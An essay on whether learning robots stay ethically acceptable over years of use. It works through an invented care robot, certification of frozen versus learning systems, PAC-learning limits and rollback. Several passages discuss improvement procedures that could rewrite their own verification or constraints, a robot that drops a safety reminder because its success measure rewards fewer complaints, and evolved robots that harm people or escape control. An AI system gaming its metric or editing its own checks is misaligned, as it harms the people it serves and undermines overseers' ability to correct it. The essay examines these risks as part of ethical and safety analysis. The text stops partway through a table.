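# Whether a learning robot can stay ethically acceptable over years of use

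## What a learning robot is and how its acceptability can change

A learning robot is a robot whose later behaviour depends on what it, or other robots in its fleet, recorded and learned after delivery. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) contrast such machines with a driverless underground train, which may respond to many inputs but always follows rules its designers set. A learning robot can pick up abilities and habits that no designer listed. Van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can fully anticipate what it will learn, even when its purpose is narrow.

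Simple learning robots have existed for some time. Menik and Jayalath (2026) note in *Beyond Tasks* that Sony's robot dog AIBO had learning mechanisms that changed its behaviour over time, but that engineers had designed most of what such robots could do. Newer robots learn more of their behaviour.

A maker can test a robot before delivery, and a buyer or regulator can approve it based on those tests. The approved version is the baseline. After years of work, everything about the robot except its casing may have changed. A robot has drifted if many changes have gradually moved its behaviour away from the baseline, even if no single change looked harmful. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows a continuously learning robot through years of ordinary use, so the evidence comes from short robot experiments, software agents and robots that did not learn. Philosophical argument addresses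 much of what this evidence does not cover.

### Where the learning sits

The most careful bookkeeping comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves through physical experience. They write the state of a robot after k rounds of work and improvement as

$$S_k = (\Theta_k, H_k, \Phi_k, D_k).$$

Θ is the set of weights, the numbers inside the robot's neural networks. In many recent robots the main network is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. H, the "harness", is everything else the robot uses at work: its memory, skills, tools and control code. D is the record of what happened when the robot acted and how earlier updates turned out. Φ is the improvement procedure, in which Adapt edits the harness, Train retrains the weights, and Ver (short for verification)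 decides which proposed changes to keep.

In a single round the robot does its tasks and the new recordings join the old ones, which turns $D_k$ into $D_{k+1}$. The procedure then produces the next generation of the robot (a subscript outside a bracket applies to all three parts inside it):

$$(\Theta, H, \Phi)_{k+1} = \Phi_k\big((\Theta, H, \Phi)_k;\, D_{k+1}\big).$$

The procedure Φ appears on both sides of the equation, which means it may rewrite itself, including the part that decides what to keep. Zhou and colleagues therefore also want an evaluator outside the robot that the procedure cannot read, train on or modify.

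An update is any lasting change to the weights, the stored memory, the skills or the robot's model of its user. A robot that drops a cup and replans on the spot has not updated anything, because the replanning ends with the episode. The notation has no separate letter for the user model. Stored notes about a person belong to H, but if the maker also trains on that person's data, traces of it end up in Θ. Someone can remove a stored note by deleting a line from a memory file, but can't remove a habit trained into the weights that way.

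A robot can learn a lot about a household without any change to its weights. The robot company AgiBot describes such a system in a report by its Yuanzheng Research Team (2026), *Learning to Live*. A small model screens the robot's video stream and picks out events worth keeping. The memory stores the source images along with written descriptions, so that the robot can later answer questions that nobody had in mind when it made the recording. Two formulas describe the learning:

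$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(M_t, \Delta E_t), \qquad T_{t+1} = T_t \cup \Delta T_t^{\text{validated}}.$$

M is the memory, ΔE is the new evidence and its interpretation, and T is the set of tools and skills. In one illustration, the robot has repeatedly seen a person take a snack, and at a later meeting it offers to fetch one. In another, it works out which bottle "my bottle" refers to from what the person once said and from earlier sightings. The second formula only adds tools and skills, and has no way to remove one that has stopped being appropriate. The work provides little evidence about long use. The test of the whole system replayed 24 hours of video from a real robot, and the AgiBot team describes the case study as limited in scale.

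### Who makes the update

The robot can update itself, for example by saving a recovery trick that worked. Its user can also update it, perhaps unknowingly. Menik and Jayalath, whose paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment, expect owners to teach companion robots through praise, correction, demonstration and repetition. An owner's irritated "not now" could then be a training signal.

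The maker can update a whole fleet at once. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports experiments in which up to 96 robots pooled their experience while deployed to improve one shared policy (the learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does), without further expert demonstrations of the right actions. An earlier system, SOP, similarly gathers recordings and human interventions from many robots and sends back new policies. The experiments measure how task performance changes as the fleet and its pooled experience grow, but not how the people around any one robot fare. They show that a robot can change because of something that happened in a stranger's kitchen. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an outside training server as part of the robot whenever the improvement procedure uses the server and the server writes to the robot's state.

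How much of this improvement is the robot's own doing? Zhou and colleagues sort systems into six levels.

| Level | Lasting change | Where the gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None that the robot makes and keeps by itself; people may still teach it | Not applicable |
| L1 | Weights or harness | On the task it practised |
| L2 | As L1, plus the improvement procedure | On the task it practised |
| L3 | Weights or harness | On other tasks |
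| L4 | As L3, plus the improvement procedure | On other tasks |
| L5 | As L4 | On other tasks, and each revised procedure improves the robot more than its predecessor did |

Two tasks are different if they require different sequences of skills. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking a cup from inside a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot has to open the door first. A robot that trains and tests on plugging in a USB connector from many starting positions is still doing only one task.

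Zhou and colleagues find no system that reaches L5. Some systems do alter their own improvement procedure, but no controlled comparison in the surveyed literature shows each revised procedure producing better improvements across tasks than the one before it, given the same starting point and budget. The evidence therefore does not yet support fears about robots that accelerate their own learning.

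The levels are a poor guide to acceptability, though. L0 includes every robot whose lasting changes depend on people who correct it or label its data. A robot that one family has taught for years would still be at L0, no matter how far it had moved from its baseline. From L1 upwards, a system must show a gain in its score, so the scale has no level for a robot that has changed for the worse.

### An invented care robot

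In an invented case, a care robot serves for eight years, starting in the flat of a seventy-nine-year-old woman. It fetches things, reminds her to take her tablets and calls for help if she falls. In the first year it learns that she gets up at six and where she leaves her glasses. It also learns that a second reminder about the tablets annoys her, so it stops giving one. A few times a year the maker sends a fleet update trained on recordings from other homes. In the seventh year she moves to a nursing home, and a man recovering from a stroke, who has never met her, takes over the flat and the robot, whose memory is still full of her habits. He sleeps late and forgets his tablets, and his grandson visits on Sundays.

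In the survey's notation, her routine is in H, the fleet updates rewrite Θ, and D has over eight years accumulated recordings of two residents and all their visitors.

### What it means to stay acceptable

A robot is ethically acceptable over time if its use is still justified to the people it affects, given how it behaves now, what information it holds about them and what they now expect. Following the philosopher Behnam Taebi, Van Lier and colleagues distinguish ethical acceptability from social acceptance, because people may accept a technology when they lack information about it or have no realistic alternative. The man in the flat may keep the robot because no human carer is available, in which case his keeping it is little evidence that the robot is ethically acceptable.

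Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions for accepting residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after all reasonable precautions. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that this risk is judged acceptable, but it does not fully settle the principles for that judgment. First, the risk has to be limited, which depends on its likelihood and severity, how vulnerable the exposed people are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up. Second, it has to be justified, taking into account who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. Third, the assessment has to remain open to revision. The conditions come from a philosophical argument, and no one has yet tried them out on a robot in service. Years of use make the third condition especially pressing, because even a sound judgment from the first year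 rests on facts that may later change.

Writers on robots and AI mostly use "sustainability" to mean materials, energy and waste, which is a different concern from whether a learning robot stays ethically acceptable. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (2021) lists the production, use and recycling of robots under sustainability and deals with unpredictable learned behaviour under a separate heading. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Sustainability* is broader and adds long-term societal well-being to protection of the environment. *Robots that Evolve with Us* (2025) comes closest to the question of lasting acceptability. Its participants imagined one modular robot that would accompany a person from childhood into old age, and "lifespan sustainability" there covers both ecological benefit and the experience of living with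 the machine. "Ethical sustainability" is not an established term for whether a learning robot stays acceptable. Environmental and ethical concerns can also conflict. For example, keeping the care robot running for a second resident avoids the need for a new machine, but it may still be the wrong thing to do.

### Three ways to lose acceptability

The most obvious reason a learning robot's acceptability can change is that the robot itself changes. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has given the most exact account of how a technology can lose a value this way. On his view, a technology embodies a value if designers built it for that value and if proper use serves the value because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because using it does not serve the well-being it was meant for. A bread knife does not embody killing, because it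 was not designed for that, though someone could kill with it. A machine that adapts may serve a value better as it adjusts to circumstances its designers did not foresee. It may also adapt until it no longer serves the value under normal conditions, in which case van de Poel says it has "disembodied" the value. He suggests restricting how a system can adapt, or monitoring it and redesigning it when necessary.

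The care robot's tablet reminders fit this description. The designers included the second reminder to protect the resident's health, but the robot learned to drop it because she disliked it. If she never misses a dose, the change does no harm and respects her wishes. If she starts to miss doses and the robot still omits the second reminder, then by responding to its user as its designers hoped, it has disembodied a value they built in.

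Some people hold that technology is neutral and would blame the whole failure on the maker or the user. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) agrees with van de Poel that technology can carry values, and supports the claim with simulations of two methods for putting moral values into AI. Those simulations concern how values are put in, which is a separate question from whether they last through years of learning. For the care robot, the dispute may matter less than it seems, because either side can ask whether the robot still serves the purpose its makers used to justify it.

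A robot can also become unacceptable without changing. Van Lier and colleagues mention playground equipment that now burns children because summers have become hotter. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues note that safety results obtained under one set of physical conditions may stop applying to a robot when those conditions drift, even if nobody has touched the software. Users change too. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a social media user who at first clicks on whatever is entertaining and later wants to click less to protect their mental health. A system that fitted the earlier wish no longer fits. The stakes are higher when the care robot gets a new resident, because staying silent after one reminder is harmless with a punctual woman but dangerous with a man who forgets.

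The third way a robot's acceptability can change is through a change in moral standards. Suppose that in the first year hardly anyone objects to a home robot that keeps video of visitors, but by the eighth year most people regard it as an intrusion on the grandson. The robot still records the same things, and the resident may be content with that. Van Lier and colleagues count genuine value change among the reasons no system can be fully aligned with human values. A change in moral standards differs from a change in one user's wishes because a practice the user still likes can become unacceptable under the new standard. It is also the hardest of the three changes to establish, since people will disagree about whether a moral standard has changed or only a fashion.

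The remedy depends on whether the robot, the resident or the moral standard has changed. A comparison with the baseline can reveal that the robot has changed, and rollback, the return to an earlier stored version, may undo the change. Neither helps much if the resident or the moral standard has changed, because the baseline itself is then out of date. Van de Poel's term "disembodiment" does not cover these cases either, because it requires that the system has adapted itself. The causes can also occur together. For example, a frail resident may ask for more help and the robot may learn to provide it. After a few years, it would be difficult to say which of the two had changed first.

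There are three competing views on what to do about this. The first is that the maker should settle the robot's behaviour before use and allow little or no later learning that could change it. The second is that the robot may keep learning as long as people can correct what it learns and someone is accountable for the result. The third is that the robot should keep learning moral norms themselves. *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics* (2018) takes this view, proposing that developers code no ethical rules into robots and let them learn such rules from their dealings with people.

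## The view that behaviour should be settled before use

People who hold this view can accept machine learning, but they think it should happen at the maker's, and that only a fixed, tested version of the robot should enter a home or workplace. When the maker finds an improvement, it tests and releases a new version. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, the record D may grow while the robot works, but the weights Θ and the harness H stay fixed until the next release.

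The people who regulate and certify aircraft and medical devices hold this view most clearly. The version for home robots is reconstructed from practice in those fields, which does not cover machines that share a flat with one person for years.

### Frozen at approval

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes models that go on learning in operation. That exclusion only limits the scope of the guidance, but EASA went further in a 2025 proposal for rules on trustworthy AI. The proposal does not at this stage permit certified systems to learn while they operate, as the agency explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation trade press article. Makers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented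 change, and they must monitor it in service.

EASA grades software by how much safety depends on it, and its guidance initially rules out learned components, even frozen ones, in the most critical grades. The agency has little operational experience with these components and no agreed way for makers to show compliance with some of the hardest requirements.

Certifiers of medical devices have become slightly more open to AI that keeps learning in use. Many medical devices need approval from a notified body, an organisation that checks products against EU law before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the German notified bodies regarded AI that keeps learning in the field as in principle not certifiable. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a joint questionnaire from the European and German associations of notified bodies, Team-NB and IG-NB, states that such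 devices are not "certifiable" unless the maker takes measures to keep them operating safely within the scope of what it has validated. The certifier BSI offers to assess both locked devices and devices that are still learning.

The exception allows quite a lot of learning. A maker could test the tablet reminder at all times between six and ten in the morning, then let the care robot learn when to give it within that range, but give the robot no way to learn to drop it. This fixes the limits of the behaviour and leaves the rest open. It is easier to defend than a total freeze on learning, because a robot that cannot remember where its owner puts her glasses is not much help to her.

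### What the maker gains by fixing the robot

Test results are evidence about the version that the maker tested, and a fixed robot is still that version years later. The law firm Hogan Lovells objects that assessment has traditionally relied on a device giving the same result under the same conditions, which does not suit devices built to keep changing. A defender of fixed versions can agree and conclude that a robot's behaviour should therefore be fixed before use, because if it may act differently next year under the same conditions, this year's test is poor evidence of how it will act then.

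Identical robots also make identical mistakes. When one of them drops a kettle in a certain way, the maker can look for the cause and correct it in all the others, whereas a thousand robots that have each learned from a different household may fail in a thousand ways. (The same uniformity puts any flaw that the maker missed into every home at once.)

Another reason to settle behaviour before use is that the people around a robot may not recognise when it has learned something dangerous. Decker, Dillmann and colleagues (2011) write in *Service robotics* that a firm can redesign a factory hall around a robot, but people can adapt everyday life to one only to a limited extent. The people around a service robot are mostly laypeople, including third parties who happen to be nearby. The maker's engineers might recognise the danger if they were present when the robot learned the behaviour.

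### The argument from the limits of prediction

The best theoretical support for caution comes from Marino and Tamburrini's *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006). They ask whether a maker could honestly state in the manual that a learning robot will behave in a certain way under normal conditions. Their answer draws on learning theory and philosophy, without any experiments.

The argument starts with a demanding standard of success called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A learner sees examples drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution and settles on a rule. The rule is approximately correct if it errs on at most a small fraction ε of cases from the same distribution. The learner must find such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples, and must do so with a reasonable amount of computing.

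Textbooks give a simple bound on how many examples are enough. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list H of possible rules, one of which is right, and picks any rule that fits all the examples it has seen. It then needs at most

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, rounded up. To see why, take a bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. It agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are no more than |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

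Suppose the care robot has to learn when a second tablet reminder is needed. It checks ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the pillbox is open and whether a visitor is present. Its rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. The rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. For 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, the bound gives 100 × (10.99 + 3.00), or 1,399 examples after rounding up. With tablets twice a day, the robot would need almost two years to collect them.

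The assumption of a fixed distribution fails in a home. In two years the woman's sleep, eyesight and prescriptions may all change, so the early examples may no longer describe her life. The guarantee concerned her mornings, so it does not apply to the man's when he takes over the flat. The robot's behaviour also affects the data it collects, because once it stops giving second reminders, it gets no new examples of their effects.

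Marino and Tamburrini add other difficulties. The theory assumes that every training example carries the right answer, but a resident who snaps "not now" may need the reminder all the same. It also assumes that the list of possible rules contains a good approximation of the right one. And some simple-looking rules resist the method altogether. They cite a proof by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant concerning rules that join two lists of conditions with an "or", for example "remind her if it is morning and the box is shut, or if it is evening and she has a visitor". (The obstacle there is computing time, on a standard assumption in complexity theory, and it applies to a learner that must state its answer in that same form. More examples would not remove it.)

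Engineers seldom have a PAC guarantee. Instead, they train a system on one set of examples and test it on another, held-back set. If it does well, they infer that it will do well on new cases. Marino and Tamburrini point out that this inference depends on both sets being representative, and that a system may overfit, fitting peculiarities of the examples at the expense of the general rule. They quote one study of an older learning method in which overfitting cut accuracy by 10 to 25% on most of the tasks. A separate test set does not rule out overfitting, because the test homes may share the peculiarities of the training homes. If engineers try many versions and keep the one with the best test score, that score also partly reflects luck.

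A robot can pass its tests by chance. One that fails at random once in a hundred attempts has a 37% probability of completing a hundred trials without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). More trials reduce this risk, but no number of trials in the maker's test flats can establish that the flats resemble the woman's home in the sixth year. Marino and Tamburrini consider the assumption that they do as hard to justify as conclusions from past experience in general, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of induction.

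With a 1% error rate and two decisions a day, the robot in the example would make about seven mistakes a year. They could be seven unnecessary reminders or seven failures to remind her when she had forgotten her heart tablets, and ε would be the same. Marino and Tamburrini stress that the PAC guarantee does not rule out the rare errors being disastrous. A maker could weight errors by harm instead of counting them, but it would then have to know how much harm the unseen cases can do.

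I think most engineers would say this supports fixed versions less than it first appears to, because a frozen neural network also learned its behaviour from examples, and the same doubts apply to it. Freezing prevents changes in the robot from making the tests out of date, but changes in the home still can. EASA's refusal to accept even frozen learned components in its most critical grades fits the argument better than freezing alone does.

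Marino and Tamburrini want such analysis to help society license a "sensible use" of learning robots, and they do not treat their argument as a reason to keep the robots out of homes. They then ask who should be held responsible for the damage.

### Should some care roles exclude learning robots?

A stricter claim is that learning on a dependent person may wrong her even if no accident follows. Decker's technology assessment, *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection* (2008), takes an ethical perspective from Kant's formula of humanity, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always also as an end and never merely as a means. Decker describes robots as primarily means to an end, analyses their use in the care of elderly or infirm people from this perspective, and then examines robot learning in the same setting. The argument that follows goes further, to excluding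 learning robots from some roles. It is a reconstruction from Kant's formula and should not be attributed to Decker.

A robot that learns in the home makes mistakes while it learns, and the resident bears the consequences, for example when it is learning to lift her out of bed. Someone who can refuse, or send the robot away, may choose to accept this, but a person with advanced dementia who needs lifting every morning can do neither. Decker and colleagues describe a related danger, that some users act by means of a robot while others, such as hospital patients, may become a "pure object" of the robotic system. On this argument, makers should not let a robot learn in any role where the person cannot consent or leave and a mistake would hurt her. This would rule out learning while lifting or feeding someone, but not while fetching slippers.

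The translation of Kant's formula in Decker's footnote leaves out the word "merely". Without that word, the formula would forbid almost all cooperation, since a patient also uses her nurse as a means. A robot that learns how a woman moves so that it can lift her more gently is learning for her benefit. This is less clear when the maker uses the recordings to improve robots for other people. Student nurses also learn on patients, and hospitals allow this under supervision. Using a fixed robot that lifts everyone the same way, even when it hurts them, hardly treats them as ends.

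Exclusion can also leave people without help. Decker notes that technology assessment weighs consequences as well as principles, and cites a German welfare organisation's 2004 estimate that the country was short of 40,000 carers. He also mentions a recommendation to give people a veto within the robot's control hierarchy, which is milder than a ban. The Kantian argument is persuasive against unsupervised trial and error on people who cannot refuse, but it is no reason to stop a robot from learning where the slippers are.

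### When a fixed robot stops fitting

Suppose the care robot never learns, and gives two reminders every morning as it did when the maker tested it. In the fifth year the woman begins to forget whether she has taken her tablets, and on some mornings the second reminder leads her to take them twice, even though the robot's behaviour has not changed.

A defender can answer that nobody approved the robot for everyone. Team-NB and IG-NB ask makers whether they have assessed the risks of using a device on a different patient population from the one they specified, and EASA expects applicants to define the conditions under which a system is meant to work. An approval therefore covers only certain users and conditions, and the woman now falls outside them, even though she still lives in the same flat. On this answer, the mistake was to go on using the robot. But somebody has to notice the change,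 and the woman, who spends the most time with the robot, is losing her memory.

A robot whose behaviour is fixed can also become ethically unacceptable as moral standards change. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2023) criticises design methods that establish the relevant values once and then treat them as settled. The paper is conceptual and takes its examples from other technologies, so it indicates what may change but not how often a home robot would be affected.

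They distinguish five types of value change. A value may be new, as sustainability was in the twentieth century. An old value may become relevant to a technology for the first time, as health did for wind turbines after studies linked their noise to health problems. Values may change in priority. Car designers used to concentrate on the people inside the car and now give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists. The meaning of a value may shift, as when people who once understood privacy as a room of one's own come to think of it as control over data. A value may also stay the same while its concrete requirements change. When the EU outlawed battery cages, farmers had to house hens differently, though animal welfare was already a concern.

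New information or experience can bring about such changes. People felt that Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, intruded on their privacy even when it was not recording. A home robot could provoke the same reaction. If its makers tested only what it stores, it could pass every privacy test and still make the grandson uncomfortable at Sunday lunch.

Van Der Weij and colleagues propose several responses. Designers can try to anticipate change by writing scenarios in which they describe present morals, imagine the controversies a new technology may provoke, and work out how people might resolve them. They can also try a technology on a small scale first, and keep monitoring values and redesigning for as long as the product is in use. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) offers a diagramming method for this continued monitoring and redesign, in which every part of the situation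 may change, including the values.

Designers can also build products that cope better with change. A product may be adaptable, like an app whose settings users can alter, or flexible, so that people can use it in different ways. The Delft example of flexibility is a thermostat that people can set by hand instead of leaving it to automatic control. This supports the case for fixed versions, because a person makes the adjustment and the maker can test every setting beforehand. Similarly, Austria's Bioethics Commission called in 2018 for robot applications that people can easily configure as practical needs change, according to the German Ethics Council's opinion on robotics in care.

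The last strategy is value robustness, which means choosing a design that remains good enough if people come to rank or interpret its values differently. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values and choosing the design with the best average score across them. But a good average can hide a disastrous score under one set, just as a low error rate can hide a disaster. To use invented scores out of ten, a care robot that keeps all its video might score 10 if convenience comes first, 9 if safety does and 1 if visitors' privacy does, an average of 6.7. One that deletes video after an hour might score 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.3. The first robot wins although it would be close to intolerable if privacy came first. A cautious designer would therefore also set a minimum score for each set of values.

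The best reply to value change from those who want behaviour settled before use is that a fixed version can be replaced. Makers have to update their software anyway. Sjoerd van der Zwaan of Solid Sands, a company that sells software-testing tools, says that machine builders used to qualify their programming tools once and then freeze them, but that security patches have made this impractical. Makers can use new versions to respond to new standards as well. Each change then comes from a decision that people have made and can defend. A robot that learns from its resident might never pick up a new standard that the resident does not share.

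The reply works less well for her own decline, because the maker sends each new release to the whole fleet on a schedule that isn't tied to her memory loss. A tested setting that gives only one reminder would protect her from the double dose if somebody visits often enough to see that she needs it and knows how to switch it on.

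## The view that learning may continue if people can correct it and answer for it

Some philosophers would let the robot keep learning in the woman's flat, as long as people can see and undo what it has learned and someone answers for what it does. She would then not have to wait for the maker's next release. These philosophers base their view on argument, comparisons with medical research and the law, and early laboratory work with robots that reproduce.

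### Why careful design is not enough

The fullest argument for correction comes from van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*. He identifies three broad causes of technology's unintended effects. Designers may have been careless, for instance by never testing the robot with a pillbox that sticks. They may have been careful but lacked knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, which he calls epistemic ignorance. Or the outcome may still be open because it depends on future events and choices, which he calls indeterminacy. For example, if the robot drops the second tablet reminder, any harm depends partly on whether the woman's daughter keeps ringing every morning, and in the first year the daughter does not yet know whether she will.

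Learning adds to both ignorance and indeterminacy. The robot acts without human interference and changes how it works in response to its surroundings, so what it does in the sixth year depends on its history as well as its design. Van de Poel adds that if engineers could predict how a system would develop, they would not need to build one that learns. This slightly overstates the point, since a maker who lets the robot choose a reminder time between six and ten knows the range but not which time it will choose. His argument is strongest for learning without such limits.

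Many AI guidelines ask designers to build in human values from the start. An expert group set up by the EU, for example, lists respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Van de Poel considers this necessary. But it amounts to taking more care, so it deals with carelessness and leaves the other two causes untouched. (He also rejects machines that reason morally about their own development, partly because he expects the added complexity to produce more surprises.)

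Van de Poel's alternative starts from "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about military drones. There it means that a human should make any decision to kill, with adequate information and enough time to reflect. Van de Poel applies the idea to how a system changes. People must be able to monitor how the robot develops over its whole life and step in when they dislike what they find.

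### Fixed rules for change, open values for behaviour

Van de Poel calls the requirements on how a system may change "meta-values". His candidates are reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. For the care robot, reversibility would mean that somebody can return it to an earlier version, and adaptability would mean that people can alter the course of its learning. Transparency would mean that they can find out how it came to behave as it does. Accountability would mean that someone has to explain and justify the changes.

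Transparency about change means explaining how a system came to behave differently, whereas AI guidelines usually call for explanations of its decisions. If the daughter asks why there was no second reminder this morning, the robot could explain that decision by saying her mother dislikes second reminders. To explain the change, someone would have to show when the robot learned to skip them, from which recordings, and whether anybody checked what it had learned. Van de Poel wants both kinds of explanation when a system makes important decisions.

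He wants the meta-values fixed permanently but leaves other values open to revision, including fairness and the avoidance of harm. People are unlikely ever to want unfair or harmful robots, but he argues that what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context than what counts as reversible, and is more likely to change. A maker that permanently built in its current idea of harm would repeat the mistake that Van Der Weij and colleagues find in design methods that settle values only once.

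The meta-values are not fully separate from ordinary values. Explaining how the robot changed requires records of the mornings on which it changed, and those records may show the woman in her nightdress. If people come to think that home robots should not keep such records, their changed view of privacy, an ordinary value, will limit how transparent the robot's development can be. On their own, the meta-values would also permit a robot that did harm reversibly, openly and with a named person in charge. Van de Poel does not claim that they are enough, since he still expects designers to build in ordinary values and people to revise them.

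People can correct a robot only if its design lets them intervene. Engineers often prevent intervention to make a product safer. On some chain saws, the chain runs only if the user presses a lock-out switch as well as the rear handle, which makes it much harder for users to cut off their own hand. Van de Poel accepts this for chain saws, but argues that AI systems should usually stay open to deliberate human intervention. Users may rank values differently from the designers, and later users, like the man who takes over the flat, may have needs that nobody considered. The same openness would let his grandson switch off the fall alarm because it is noisy. Van de Poel grants that misuse may become more likely and would weigh that risk case by case.

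### Rolling back the care robot

Van de Poel suggests that an AI system could store versions of itself, so that people can return to an earlier one as they do with software. Suppose the care robot saves a version on the first of every month. In November of the first year it learns to omit the second reminder. In October of the fifth year the daughter finds a pillbox with eleven full compartments that should be empty. A technician restores the version from 1 November of the first year, and the robot loses almost four years of learning.

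| What has happened since the stored version | After a full rollback |
|---|---|
| The robot learned to omit the second reminder | It gives the reminder again |
| It learned to keep her walking frame within reach | It leaves the frame where it stands |
| The maker sent updates, some of which closed security holes | The holes are open until someone reinstalls the updates |
| She relied on the robot and threw away her paper tablet chart | She has no chart |
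| She missed doses and spent a week in hospital | Nothing changes |
| The maker trained other robots on recordings from her flat | The other robots keep what they learned |

Even the restored reminder may not be what she needs, because it brings back the risk of a double dose now that her memory is failing.

A more selective technician could restore only the part that went wrong. That is easy if the habit is a note in the harness H. If it is in the weights Θ, she would have to restore old weights and lose everything else that training had added since. She could also try to train the habit out of the current weights, but that would be another update that somebody would have to test.

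The habit may also come back. A sensible technician would keep the record D, because it holds the evidence of what went wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' notation she then moves the robot from version k to an earlier version j but keeps the later record:

$$(\Theta_k, H_k, \Phi_k, D_k) \;\longrightarrow\; (\Theta_j, H_j, \Phi_j, D_k), \qquad j < k.$$

At the next update, the old procedure $\Phi_j$ uses a record that contains every "not now" of the past four years, and it may well drop the reminder again. To prevent this, someone has to change the procedure or keep those recordings out of the training data, and she can do that only if she knows which recordings taught the robot the habit. Van de Poel also wants transparency because people need to know how an undesirable development came about to keep it from happening again.

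In a footnote he says he requires only the system's evolution to be reversible, since it would be unrealistic to require that all its consequences be reversible too. That is a large exception for someone who has been in hospital, and it means the value of rollback depends on how soon somebody notices the problem. If the daughter had opened the pillbox after a week of missed doses, she might have prevented most of the harm.

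### Can anyone make a constraint immutable?

Van de Poel wants engineers to build the meta-values into AI systems as immutable hard constraints, so that the systems cannot lose them while adapting, but he does not describe how. If a robot's improvement procedure can rewrite itself, it might also rewrite any constraint it has access to. Engineers would therefore have to keep the stored versions and the rules for restoring them somewhere the robot cannot write to, as with the outside evaluator that Zhou and colleagues want.

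That protects the constraint from the robot but not from the maker, who holds the keys and may stop paying for storage or go bankrupt. A completely unchangeable mechanism would also be undesirable, because engineers must be able to repair security flaws in the rollback software. The requirement to have a working way to roll the robot back can stay fixed, but a regulator or a contract has to enforce it. The need for outside enforcement is even clearer for accountability, because engineers can make a log that nobody can alter but can't ensure that someone reads it and has to respond.

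In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider a more extreme case, in which robots reproduce and evolve. Each robot has a digital specification, the counterpart of DNA. Software combines the specifications of two robots or randomly changes one, and automated equipment builds the offspring from printed and ready-made parts. Robots that do their task well have more offspring. When the paper appeared, most such evolution took place in computer simulations, though a few laboratories had built successive generations of simple robots. The paper is a review with an ethical argument and reports no original experiments.

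Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering, because people design a process that designs the robots. They warn that the robots could multiply until they use up local resources. Robots may also evolve traits that help with the task but harm people, such as taking houses apart for the stones, because selection rewards only success at the task. Robots that are steadier or cleverer than people may end up arranging people's lives, as parents do for a child.

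The paper proposes to control the process at a few points. Robots would reproduce only in a central facility, where staff could limit their numbers, test each newborn robot and stop reproduction with a "kill switch". Simulations might give some warning of where evolution was heading, although accurate prediction is not yet possible. Designers could also instil values, such as not wanting to reproduce elsewhere. But these values may change along with the rest of the robot, so somebody would have to check that each new robot still has them. Eiben and colleagues say that combining immutable values with changing features requires new technology, which is a reason to doubt that van de Poel's hard constraints would be easy to implement.

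The care robot's maker is in a similar position, even though the robot does not breed, because the maker designs the improvement procedure and leaves the habits to be learned. If the procedure measures success by the number of complaints, dropping the second reminder counts as a success because the woman stops complaining. A service that tests every lasting change before the robot may use it could be the counterpart to the central facility. It would give people one place to stop a bad update, but it would also slow learning, and recordings from the flat might have to leave the home for the tests.

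Some obstacles to correction are emotional. Eiben and colleagues point out that people grow fond of robots and might be unable to bring themselves to use the kill switch on an endearing one. The woman might refuse a rollback, even if it made medical sense, because it would erase what the robot had learned about her.

### Treating a home as an experiment

Even with good arrangements for correction, people live with a machine whose effects nobody fully knows. Van de Poel (2015) had already addressed this problem more generally in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, starting from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. People can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it is often too well established to change easily.

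Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust, rather than try harder to foresee its effects, as is usual. Karl Popper had argued for a similar approach to politics, in which "piecemeal" social change proceeds through limited experiments from which people can learn. On this view, introducing any technology with little operational experience behind it is already a social experiment, and the choice is whether to conduct it deliberately and responsibly.

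Van de Poel thinks informed consent, which medical researchers would ask for, works poorly for technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected, and requiring each person's consent would give each of them a veto, however large the benefits to others. Nor can anybody inform people about risks that are still unknown. He therefore goes back to the principles behind consent. He sorts the articles of three codes of research ethics (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) under four principles of medical ethics, then adapts the result to technology, which gives him sixteen conditions.

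| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits; monitoring that takes account of privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; gradual scaling up; flexibility, with no lock-in; no loss of resilience |
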